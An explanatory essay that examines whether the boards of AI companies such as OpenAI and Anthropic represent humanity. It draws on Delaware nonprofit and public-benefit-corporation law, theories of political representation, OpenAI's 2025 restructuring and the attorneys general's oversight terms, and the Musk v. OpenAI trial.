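# Whether an AI company's board represents humanity or business and government

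## What a company board does, and what representing humanity would mean

A board of directors has final legal authority over a company. It hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the company's largest decisions. In most companies the shareholders elect the directors, and few people expect the board to represent anyone else. But two of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), say they exist to benefit humanity. Both have given a body other than their outside investors the power to choose some or all of the directors, so that the board will keep to that purpose when investors would prefer something else.

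The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's *Charter*, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. Trustees owe one to the people whose money they look after. Anthropic's own charter includes a similar aim, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

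Critics answer that humanity chose none of these directors. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had elected him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few people making such decisions, and gave this as a reason for regulation. Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) noted that a nonprofit devoted to humanity's needs would keep control of OpenAI, but that it remained unclear how humanity would get a say in running it. Some critics go further and argue that these boards in practice serve investors, executives and governments.

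The company and its critic can both be telling the truth. Directors may sincerely work for the good of people who had no part in choosing them. Whether they represent those people depends on what a board can decide and how we define "represent".

### What a board decides and what it leaves to executives

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware's company law governs their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board either manages the company's business itself or directs the people who do. In any sizeable company, it does the second. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to that law, the board's tasks include setting and overseeing long-term plans and strategy, and hiring and firing the executive officers. Some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's.

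Executives and their staff do nearly everything else. An AI company's board might approve billions of dollars in financing, or adopt a policy on how the company tests a model before release. The staff then design the tests, run them, interpret the results and tell the directors what they found. Directors are allowed to rely on this work. According to the State of Delaware, they need to review only information material to their decision, though they should read it critically. An outside director who wants to know whether a new model is safe to release will therefore usually start from a summary prepared by colleagues of the people who built it.

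Directors steer and supervise a company but don't run it day to day, which limits any claim about whom a board represents. They do not write the code or negotiate most of the contracts, so a company can behave badly even when its board means well. Directors who distrust the chief executive's judgement can ask questions, demand a delay or refuse approval. If the disagreement persists, their only remaining option is dismissal, which is their strongest power but a blunt one. Within those limits, directors have wide discretion, so their character and loyalties matter a great deal. Delaware courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in the outcome.

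### Three legal forms

An ordinary corporation may pursue any lawful business, and its directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. They can consider workers, customers or the wider public, but in Delaware only so far as doing so also advances the stockholders' financial interests, as Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains. Such a board can spend heavily on safety if it believes that accidents would ruin the business, but not purely for the public's sake. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are ordinary corporations.

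A nonprofit has no owners entitled to its profits. Its money must go to its stated purpose, and Axios notes that state attorneys general are the main regulators who check this in the United States. In a letter defending its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) recalled that its founders set it up as a charity in 2015 because they thought a charity would serve their mission most effectively. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opponents of the restructuring addressed to the officials who regulate the charity, draws on the same history to identify the public as the nonprofit's beneficiaries.

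The public benefit corporation falls between an ordinary for-profit company and a nonprofit. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines it as a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and one or more public benefits named in its charter. The statute sets no weights for this balance, and it gives the people affected by the company's conduct no right to enforce the duty against a director. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation now controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that builds and sells the company's AI. When OpenAI announced the plan in May 2025, it said that the new company would have the same mission as the nonprofit.

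The public does not elect company boards. Shareholders elect a corporation's directors unless its charter gives that right to someone else, and a nonprofit's directors commonly choose their own successors. If a board represents humanity, it must do so in some sense that does not depend on a public vote.

### What "represent" can mean

Discussions of representation usually start with *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. She examined how people use the word and found several distinct ideas behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises these ideas and the standard for judging each.

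Two of the ideas concern formal arrangements. Authorisation is the process by which a representative gains the position, such as an election or an appointment. Accountability is the ability of the represented to punish a representative who fails them, or at least get a response. Neither measures how well the representative behaves in office, so a properly elected member of parliament may still do the job badly. Descriptive representation means that the representative shares the background, experiences or interests of the represented. Symbolic representation is the way a monarch or a flag stands for a nation, and it is judged by whether people accept the symbol. Substantive representation is what the representative does, judged by whether it serves the interests of the represented.

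Pitkin put most weight on substance, defining representation as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". She thought that some disputes about representation could be partly settled by asking which sense each side had in mind. This helps with AI companies, because a firm that cites its mission is making a claim about substance, while a critic who asks who elected the directors is asking about authorisation. But it doesn't fully settle the dispute, because Pitkin's definition also requires responsiveness. A board that worked faithfully for humanity's good but could not be influenced by outsiders' objections would meet only the first half of the definition.

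A board that doesn't face a vote might still be responsive by explaining its decisions. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes between accountability in which the represented can penalize their representative and accountability in which the representative explains what she did and why. She cites the published opinions of the US Supreme Court as an example of explanation that goes only one way, from judges to the public. A company board could similarly publish its reasons for approving a risky release.

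Mansbridge also argues that penalties are often a poor way to get good behaviour and that choosing people who already want the right things can work better. AI companies with a public mission rely heavily on this idea, trying to seat directors who care about the mission for its own sake and then trusting them to act on it. In Mansbridge's model, however, the people being represented choose their representatives. At these companies, someone else chooses the directors on humanity's behalf, so humanity has to trust the intentions of both the selectors and the directors.

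The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane identified seven ways to constrain unelected international bodies. Superiors can discipline subordinates, parent organisations can supervise, funders can withhold money, courts can punish, investors and customers can go elsewhere, peers can criticise, and public disapproval can damage a reputation. All of these can constrain an AI company to some degree, but different people control them. Investors can withhold money, but a member of the public in Kenya or Peru has little more than a small influence on the company's reputation.

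### Trustees, delegates and claims to speak for others

In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that their member of parliament owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment", and would betray them if he sacrificed that judgment to their opinion. He thought a representative should be a trustee, who does what he thinks best for the people he serves, rather than a delegate, who carries out their expressed wishes. The directors of an AI company can hardly be humanity's delegates, since humanity has sent them no instructions, so if they represent humanity at all, they do so as trustees.

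Burke's version of trusteeship had two supports that an AI company lacks. He described Parliament as the assembly of "one nation, with one interest", so a conscientious member had a common good to seek. He also had to seek re-election, and by 1780 he had lost so much support in Bristol that he withdrew from the poll.

Andrew Rehfeld, a more recent theorist, thinks that the contrast between trustee and delegate combines three separate questions: whether a representative aims at the good of all or of some part, whether she relies on her own judgement or someone else's, and how sensitive she is to sanctions. His scheme suits company boards better than Burke's, because a director may aim at the good of everyone and think for herself, and still be acutely aware that investors could refuse the next round of funding. Burke would have called her a trustee, a label that leaves out the pressure from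 investors covered by Rehfeld's third question.

*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) argues that theorists have paid too much attention to elections. Saward holds that representation begins when someone claims to stand for others, and that anyone may make such a claim. The maker of a claim presents an audience with a subject that stands for an object, which in turn relates to a referent. OpenAI's *Charter* fits these terms well. OpenAI is both the maker and the subject. The object is humanity as the company portrays it, a single body that wants AGI and wants the benefits spread widely. The referent is the world's actual population, which includes people who would rather nobody built AGI. Employees, donors, regulators and customers are the audience. Much of the dispute over AI companies concerns how humanity as portrayed differs from the people who exist.

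Such a claim can always be challenged. Saward describes audiences "reading back" a claim by asking, in effect, what entitles the speaker to say what the audience wants. Cooper's question to Amodei was an example. Saward cites Michael Howard, who led the British Conservatives into the 2005 election claiming that the public was deeply worried about immigration. The voting did not support his claim. There is no comparable election to test a company's claim to serve humanity.

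Saward later proposed in *Making Representations* that a claim to represent people gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. It is hard to say who that constituency is when the claimant has defined it. Thomas Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* sets out the worry that unelected representatives who create their own constituency escape the constraints that elections are supposed to provide. Employees and customers have their own reasons to accept a company's claim to represent humanity, so their acceptance would be weak evidence that humanity had accepted it.

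### Whose interests would have to count

One answer to whom a board should represent comes from what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, introduce it with the plot of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire sets out to cool the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from a giant gun in Texas. Some countries gain a milder climate and others get worse storms. Texas does not care, the US government does not notice, and nobody else has a say. The same question of who should have a say arises when a board controls an AI company whose products could change work, medicine and warfare across the world.

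The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that the all-affected principle must give a say to everyone whom any available option could affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) reconstructs his reasoning. Suppose that only people whose situation a decision actually changes may take part in it. Often nobody can know who they are until the decision has been made. For example, a board must either release a model or hold it back. Release may put some translators out of work, while delay may deprive some patients of a treatment that the model would have helped to find. The rule would then have the absurd result that only the translators would have a say if the board chose release, and only the patients if it chose delay.

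But a company's options are endless, because it could spend any of its money or computing time on something else that would help somebody else. According to Lagerspetz, Goodin accepts the implication that, ideally, nearly everyone alive would have a vote on nearly every decision made anywhere. Goodin grants that this is impractical and suggests looking for arrangements that come as close to it as possible.

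The main objection is that people turned to this principle to work out who should take part in a decision, and a principle that includes everyone doesn't help them do that. Lagerspetz argues that aiming for the nearest workable approximation doesn't help either, because nobody has a way to measure which approximation is nearest. If all of humanity cannot take part in a decision, the citizens of one country are not necessarily the next best group. A panel of Americans advising an American AI company might be worth having for other reasons, but its agreement would not count as partial consent from humanity.

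Defenders have replied by narrowing the principle. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, counts only essential interests in self-development and self-determination. That would exclude a claim based on disliking a chatbot's tone but keep one based on losing one's livelihood. Fung and Gray observe that people can have influence without a vote. A worker has influence through a union, and a rule requiring decision-makers to study the effects of their decisions gives weaker protection to people who never speak at all. They also suggest a more modest use of the principle, as a tripwire that prompts investigation when a decision damages the important interests of people who have no influence over it. In this weaker form, the principle survives the objection and still has force against AI companies.

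Whether it applies to companies is open to dispute, because Goodin's formulation concerns governments. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that states once had good reason to give votes to people living near one another, because neighbours had the most frequent, certain and far-reaching dealings with each other, and that globalisation has weakened this reason. He adds that economic and social actors may well drive most of today's action at a distance. That makes the extension to companies natural, and several contributors to the volume that Fung and Gray introduce do extend it.

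A rival principle gives a say only to those who are subject to a government's laws, so companies, which make no laws, would not have to give anyone a say. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of this rival has serious difficulties and needs the all-affected principle to supplement it. Zoltán Miklósi, in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, objects that arguments from the all-affected principle to global democracy never make clear what is wrong with being affected. Anna Stilz points out that churches, universities and corporations can govern themselves legitimately without giving every member an equal vote. A defender of OpenAI or Anthropic could borrow her argument, though it is stronger for a church, whose decisions mostly affect its members, than for a company that says its product will transform the world.

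### The guardian's case

Suppose a child's parents have died and a court appoints a guardian. The child did not choose her, may dislike her, and differs from her in age and experience. She may still serve the child well by finding a good school, keeping the inheritance safe, and consenting to an operation that the child is afraid of. The child cannot dismiss her, but the court can check how she spent the money, listen to a worried teacher, and replace her. Few people would call the guardianship illegitimate because the child never voted. A good guardian represents the child in substance, without the child's authorisation or any resemblance to the child, and is accountable to a third party who acts for the child.

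A company that says it works for humanity is asking the public to see its directors as guardians. The comparison is partly fair, and it shows that the lack of an election doesn't settle whether directors represent humanity. But humanity is much harder to represent than an ordinary ward.

People disagree about what AI should do for humanity, how quickly, and at what risk. Someone with an incurable disease may want development to go as fast as possible, while a healthy young parent may gladly wait twenty years for a small gain in safety. Theorists offer little help in choosing between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars of representation have no agreed account of interests that researchers could use, and many political scientists have fallen back on what people say they want. Directors who act for humanity's benefit therefore have to decide whose idea of benefit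 to use. A child's guardian seldom faces that choice so starkly, because adults mostly agree about what a child needs.

Many of the people with the most at stake are not yet born and cannot choose their representatives, though a board can appoint someone to speak for them. Lagerspetz does not regard this surrogate representation as a form of participation, because representation is relevant to participation only when the represented can authorise their representatives. Surrogate representation might improve the moral quality of decisions, and that is all a company can mean when it claims to represent future generations.

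No court supervises a board on humanity's behalf the way a court supervises a child's guardian. If a guardian sells the child's house to a friend at half its value, the court can order her to repay the loss, but no comparable body could hear a complaint that a board had neglected humanity's interests. State attorneys general can hold a charity to account, but the attorney general of Delaware answers to Delaware, and people in Lagos or Jakarta have no equivalent official with power over OpenAI.

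Children, finally, need guardians because they cannot yet judge for themselves, but most of humanity can. On Pitkin's account, the represented must be capable of action and judgement, and must not object to what the representative does in their name. Anyone who treats competent adults as wards can be accused of paternalism, even if those adults benefit. Fung and Gray report that Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich make this argument about the Gates Foundation, which put some $100 million into treating HIV and AIDS in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but over the same period infant mortality grew and maternal mortality rose sharply. Some observers blame the foundation's high pay for drawing health workers away from primary care. Saunders-Hastings and Reich hold that the people of Botswana should have had a say even if the programme had done only good. The case also suggests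 a practical reason to consult local people, who may notice harms that a distant benefactor has missed.

### Capture and honest disagreement

To say that a board serves investors or the state is to accuse it of capture, which happens when a body meant to serve the public gradually starts serving a narrower interest. The term comes from the study of regulators, some of which came to favour the industries they were supposed to police. Capture does not require bribery or even bad faith. Directors may come to share the views of investors and executives without noticing if they hear from them every day and almost never from anyone else.

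Capture is hard to prove because reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity. It is especially hard to prove at an AI company, which can connect almost any profitable step to its mission. As Axios observes, the company can always argue that it needs more revenue to pay for engineers and computing power, and that humanity gains nothing if a rival with no mission wins the race. That argument may well be correct, but it also justifies whatever investors want, so a single commercial decision is little evidence of a board's loyalties.

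A pattern of decisions can be stronger evidence of capture than a single decision. A board might promise outside testers a month with each new model, then approve a release after a week because a competitor has just launched. A director might honestly believe that the competitor's lead is the greater danger. But if the board then shortens the tests before every funding round and never lengthens them, and the directors who objected have left, honest disagreement becomes a weaker explanation, because it would sometimes lead to longer tests. Capture is the likely explanation if the errors always favour the same party and that party had a means of pressure, such as money or a contract the company needed. The case is stronger still if informed people with no stake in the company would have decided differently on the same facts. Evidence against capture would include recorded dissent, reasons published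 at the time, and decisions that plainly hurt the party suspected of controlling the board.

Ebrahim's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* notes that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped its earlier aim of building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Gioino (2026), in *Fortune*, linked the loss of the safety wording to the restructuring and reported concern that the company would now give safety less weight. But the wording she describes as new, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, was already the mission in the 2018 *Charter*, so OpenAI did not invent it to please investors. The deletion is compatible with capture, but also with OpenAI updating the tax form to match its website.

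Changes to specific promises matter more, because outsiders need fixed promises to measure later conduct against. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the company's newer principles replace many of the *Charter*'s commitments about its own behaviour with suggestions for the whole industry. If that reading is right, both the board and its critics will find it harder to show whether the board has kept its word.

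### Four tests for a board

Pitkin's ideas provide four tests for a company board. Symbolic representation is of little use here, because a company can gain acceptance as a symbol through good publicity without changing how it makes decisions.

A representative has authorisation if those represented chose the representative or agreed to the way of choosing. Citizens do not pick most judges, for example, but they accept the constitution under which somebody else does. A company might argue that it has this indirect kind of authorisation. Elected legislators in Delaware wrote the law on public benefit corporations, and OpenAI says that it decided to keep its nonprofit in control after talking to civic leaders and to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. This provides some authorisation, but only a little, because it comes from the voters of two American states and the company would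 be claiming to represent everyone alive.

A representative is accountable to the people she represents if they can demand reasons from her, sanction her, or remove her. A board's accountability depends on who holds each of these powers in practice. Directors who must explain themselves to investors every quarter, but never to the public, are accountable to investors rather than the public.

Descriptive representation asks whether representatives resemble those they represent in background and experience. No board of a dozen people can mirror eight billion, and Pitkin herself thought that voters should judge representatives by what they do, not what they look like. Anne Phillips later argued that resemblance still matters because people from excluded groups raise interests that everyone else has overlooked. Mansbridge thinks resemblance is most useful where groups distrust one another or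 where people have not yet worked out their interests. The effects of advanced AI are new enough that many people have not yet worked out their interests in it. Iris Marion Young cautions that one member of a group may speak for some of the group at the expense of others, so a single director from India or Nigeria would not be enough to represent either country.

Substantive representation means acting in the interests of the people represented. The companies themselves invite this test, but it is the hardest to apply because people disagree about what those interests are. The best evidence comes from cases where a company's mission conflicted with its financial interests and the directors had to choose between them.

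## Whose interests the law tells directors to weigh, and who can enforce it

Suppose a board knowingly approves the release of an unsafe AI model because a delay would cost the company a large contract. The company's legal form determines whether the directors have broken any duty to the public and whether anyone can sue them for it. The directors of a charity must serve its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can sue them if they don't. The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the public's interests against their shareholders', and only shareholders can sue over how they do this. OpenAI has one board of each kind, and nearly the same people sit on both.

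### The duty of a charity's directors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates a company and limits what its directors may do, described a corporation "not organized for the private gain of any person". Latsonas (2026) notes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that later articles in the certificate irrevocably dedicate the nonprofit's property to research on safe AI and bar any of its income or assets from benefiting a director or other private person. An amended version from 2020 gives the nonprofit's purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

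Latsonas compares a charity to a friend who cycles the length of Japan to raise money for a library at risk of closing. She may deduct her travel costs, but the rest belongs to the library, however much she raises. Delaware's courts hold directors to a similar standard. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the state's Supreme Court found that people who control a foundation with a limited charitable purpose have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. Not for Private Gain (2025), a group of lawyers, academics and former OpenAI employees, relied on this case to oppose the company's restructuring. It argued that a transaction that clearly threatens a charity's purpose has no legal force, even if disinterested directors approved it. Such approval would usually protect the directors of an ordinary company.

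Officials in California and Delaware treat the public as the beneficiary of the directors' duty. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement with OpenAI, states that the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

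Latsonas doubts that a duty this broad can bind anyone. He cites *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case about two men who had joined together to lease and develop a property. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a more valuable deal, and Salmon took it without telling Meinhard. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that Salmon owed his partner the "punctilio of an honor the most sensitive" and should have let him share the opportunity. The beneficiary and his loss were clear in that case, but eight billion people who want different things from AI have no common loss to point to.

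This objection is strong against the sentence in OpenAI's *Charter* that declares a primary fiduciary duty to humanity, but weaker against the certificate. Charities commonly serve people whom nobody could list, such as the poor or the sick, so the law holds directors to a purpose rather than to each beneficiary's wishes. If the Foundation's directors gave its shares to their relatives, a court could find a breach without deciding what humanity wants. An early release of a risky model would be much harder to judge, because the directors could argue that humanity would gain from it.

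As Latsonas explains, neither donors nor the people a charity is meant to help can sue to make it spend its money as they expected. State attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing the duty.

Between 2019 and 2025, the duty to put the mission first also covered OpenAI's business. The nonprofit set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise capital and managed it through a wholly owned company. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) says the company told investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Every investor signed an agreement containing the same rule. Turning the business into a public benefit corporation would, by default, replace that rule with a looser one.

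### The looser duty of a public benefit corporation

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. Latsonas illustrates the conflict with a cyclist who has promised both to earn her backers a profit and to save a library, so every dollar she gives to one is withheld from the other. He notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what a proper balance requires.

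Section 365(b) then narrows the duty. A director does not owe a duty to a person merely because that person would gain from the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A director satisfies her duties to the company and its stockholders if her decision is informed, she has no personal interest in it, and it is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is easy to meet. For example, directors might read a worrying safety report, discuss it for an afternoon and release the model anyway because they think the revenue will pay for better safety research. They would meet the condition because some sensible people would agree with them.

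Section 365(c) also protects directors by providing that owning shares in the company does not by itself give them a conflict of interest when they balance the interests. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict but fails to balance the interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. This affects the damages she could owe in a lawsuit, since Delaware lets companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

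Under section 366, the board must also report to stockholders on the company's public benefit at least every two years. It must state its objectives and the standards it uses to measure progress, give facts based on those standards, and assess its own success. The company may publish the report or hire an outside certifier, but the statute requires neither. Latsonas asked Greg Curtis about this. Curtis runs the nonprofit shareholder of Patagonia, an outdoor-clothing company and one of the best-known public benefit corporations. He worried that boards have much freedom in how they report on themselves, and that companies can use the public benefit form to look good while carrying on as usual.

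Section 367 determines who may sue over how directors balance these interests. As of August 2026, the plaintiffs together had to own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares traded on a national stock exchange, the plaintiffs had to own either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever was less.

The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gave OpenAI's value as $852 billion. While a company of that size stays private, the 2% holding needed to sue is worth roughly $17 billion. If Anthropic's shares traded on an exchange at $83, anyone with about 24,100 of them, worth about $2 million, could sue over how the board balanced competing interests, and so could a group of small investors who together held that many. A person whom Claude had badly harmed, but who owned no shares, could not. She might sue for her own injury under ordinary liability law, but that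 case would be about whether the company had wronged her, not whether its directors had given the public's interests enough weight.

A campaign group with $2 million could in principle buy enough shares to sue. But a shareholder who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the directors acted, so the group would have to buy them before it knew which decision it wanted to challenge. It would then have to overcome the protection that section 365(b) gives directors.

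Other shareholders have little reason to bring such a case. Not for Private Gain argued that only people with a strong financial reason to tip the balance towards profit would be able to sue. In a follow-up letter that May, Not for Private Gain (2025) added that no reported case had enforced a company's public benefit mission in the decade or so since Delaware passed the law. The OpenAI Foundation is an unusual shareholder because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group and has its own duty to the mission. It could sue, but its directors would mostly be suing themselves, and they can already replace OpenAI Group's board, which is simpler.

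### The attorneys general and the limits of their reach

The officials who matter most to OpenAI's legal accountability are therefore the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Kathy Jennings has authority over the nonprofit because OpenAI incorporated it in Delaware. Rob Bonta supervises charities that do business or hold assets in California, wherever they incorporated.

Sources disagree about how far this authority extends into the business. Latsonas writes that attorneys general have general oversight of public benefit corporations as well as nonprofits. Not for Private Gain's May letter says that they supervise the nonprofit's board but, unless a crime is involved, cannot directly challenge a public benefit corporation's decision to put profit before purpose. The wording of section 367 favours the letter's narrower view, because it covers every type of action to enforce the balancing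 requirement and makes no exception for public officials who own no shares. An attorney general can reach OpenAI's business through the charity that controls it and any promises OpenAI has made to the state. Anthropic did not start as a charity, so neither attorney general has comparable power over it.

### The argument over OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to let a public benefit corporation run its business. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend its money on causes such as health care, education and science. Not for Private Gain's April 2025 letter asked the attorneys general to stop the plan. Its signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

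The letter's central argument was that the charity exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only one way to do that. No sum of money could serve this purpose as well as control of a leading AI company, so no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing it. The signatories imagined a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They also cited Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Senate, in which he called humanity, rather than investors, the nonprofit's principal beneficiary. Under the plan, the public would lose a duty that the attorneys general could enforce, and only shareholders could sue.

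OpenAI wanted to restructure so it could compete for staff and investment, but the signatories replied that its structure was always meant to involve competitive disadvantages. In its *Charter*, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful, like-minded project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The nonprofit's board could already consider investors' interests when doing so helped the mission. The signatories argued that the restructuring would let the board favour investors even when this did not help the mission.

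On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later it made its case in the letter to Bonta, which answered a separate petition from nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders. OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to any sale or change of mission. It also argued that it needed to change its structure to raise money. It said that GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. It added that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. OpenAI warned that if it fell behind, AGI might end up with a few powerful companies that had no charitable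 mission.

This is a serious argument, since a charity can't do work it can't afford. It explains why OpenAI wanted to offer investors ordinary shares, but not why the directors should owe the mission a weaker duty, a point Not for Private Gain pressed in its May letter. A director whom the nonprofit appoints to a public benefit corporation has the same duty to balance the three interests as one whom investors appoint. The nonprofit could dismiss her for favouring profit, but her successor would face the same facts and law and might feel bound to decide the same way. Not for Private Gain proposed writing the mission's priority into the new company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI had already raised billions of dollars under an agreement with such a clause, which weakens any objection that it would scare off investors.

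### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025, Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for concessions; Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20. The most important one partly adopts the critics' solution. OpenAI Group's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. OpenAI had earlier promised only that the mission would always guide safety decisions, which would have left room for other considerations.

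If engineers ask for three more weeks to find out whether a model can help criminals break into hospital computers, the directors are not allowed to count the lost revenue as a reason to refuse. When they decide what to charge schools in Kenya, however, the ordinary three-way balance applies, and they may give considerable weight to shareholders' returns.

The directors could still turn down the engineers by reasoning that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful rival, which would be worse for humanity. The rule permits this argument because it concerns the mission. What counts as "safety and security" is also unclear. Not for Private Gain regretted that the rule does not expressly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission.

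Other terms protect the Safety and Security Committee. It remains a committee of the Foundation, and can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend the board's meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. OpenAI Group must also give the committee, by contract, an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Some of the details are in an unpublished board resolution from September 2024, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what the committee has the right to approve.

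Some protections are weaker than they appear. OpenAI Group must publish the *Charter* as the principles it will follow, but *Not for Private Gain* points out that the promise to stop competing would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate. The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, and California's agreement does not stop the Foundation's board from giving up those shares.

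Attorney General Bonta entered into California's agreement with OpenAI on behalf of the people of California, and parts of it concern the state's own interests. Its opening paragraphs mention the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and its first term keeps the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company there. OpenAI must give him notice before it moves either one. None of this obviously conflicts with humanity's interests, and a state official has every reason to want it. But Bonta was bargaining partly for California, and nobody in the negotiations had the job of bargaining only for people in other countries.

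### How the states monitor the terms

The attorneys general have regular access to the company. Under California's agreement, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior staff of OpenAI Group every quarter. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and he can hire experts to review the proposed change at the Foundation's expense. A court in San Francisco would settle any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. OpenAI Group must also report publicly on its mission every year, whereas the statute requires only a report to stockholders every two years.

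With these powers, an attorney general could in principle go to court if the Foundation's directors kept OpenAI Group directors who were undermining the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The attorney general, who has a modest staff, would first have to find out that this had happened and then persuade a judge that it was a breach of duty rather than a poor decision made in good faith.

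Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been known to impose its values on the business. Kolter has since offered some evidence to the contrary. He testified in court in 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. Not for Private Gain (2026) noted in September that he did not give enough detail for outsiders to know when or why this happened. His testimony therefore shows that the committee uses its powers, but not how forcefully it is willing to use them.

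The same group found early signs of weak oversight. As of early September 2026, it could find no public evidence that the Foundation had dedicated staff to help the committee's part-time members supervise a company with thousands of employees. OpenAI had agreed to name a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring. It had not yet done so, but it was not in breach because it had until late October. Its first annual report on the mission was due at about the same time.

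### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk made the most ambitious private attempt to enforce OpenAI's charitable promises. He co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million through an intermediary, left its board in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. He claimed they had broken a charitable trust, meaning an obligation to use his gifts for the charity's purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves. He asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the 2025 restructuring, and order the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The Free Press Journal put the sum at $150 billion.

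Musk sued OpenAI as a donor. Donors cannot normally enforce a charity's purpose, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let his claims go to trial. Former employees who shared some of his concerns took part only by submitting a brief. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, and that he had himself proposed a for-profit structure, provided he controlled it.

The trial left the main question undecided. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, respectively. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had occurred before those dates, though he had testified that he understood the full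 extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and said that substantial evidence supported it.

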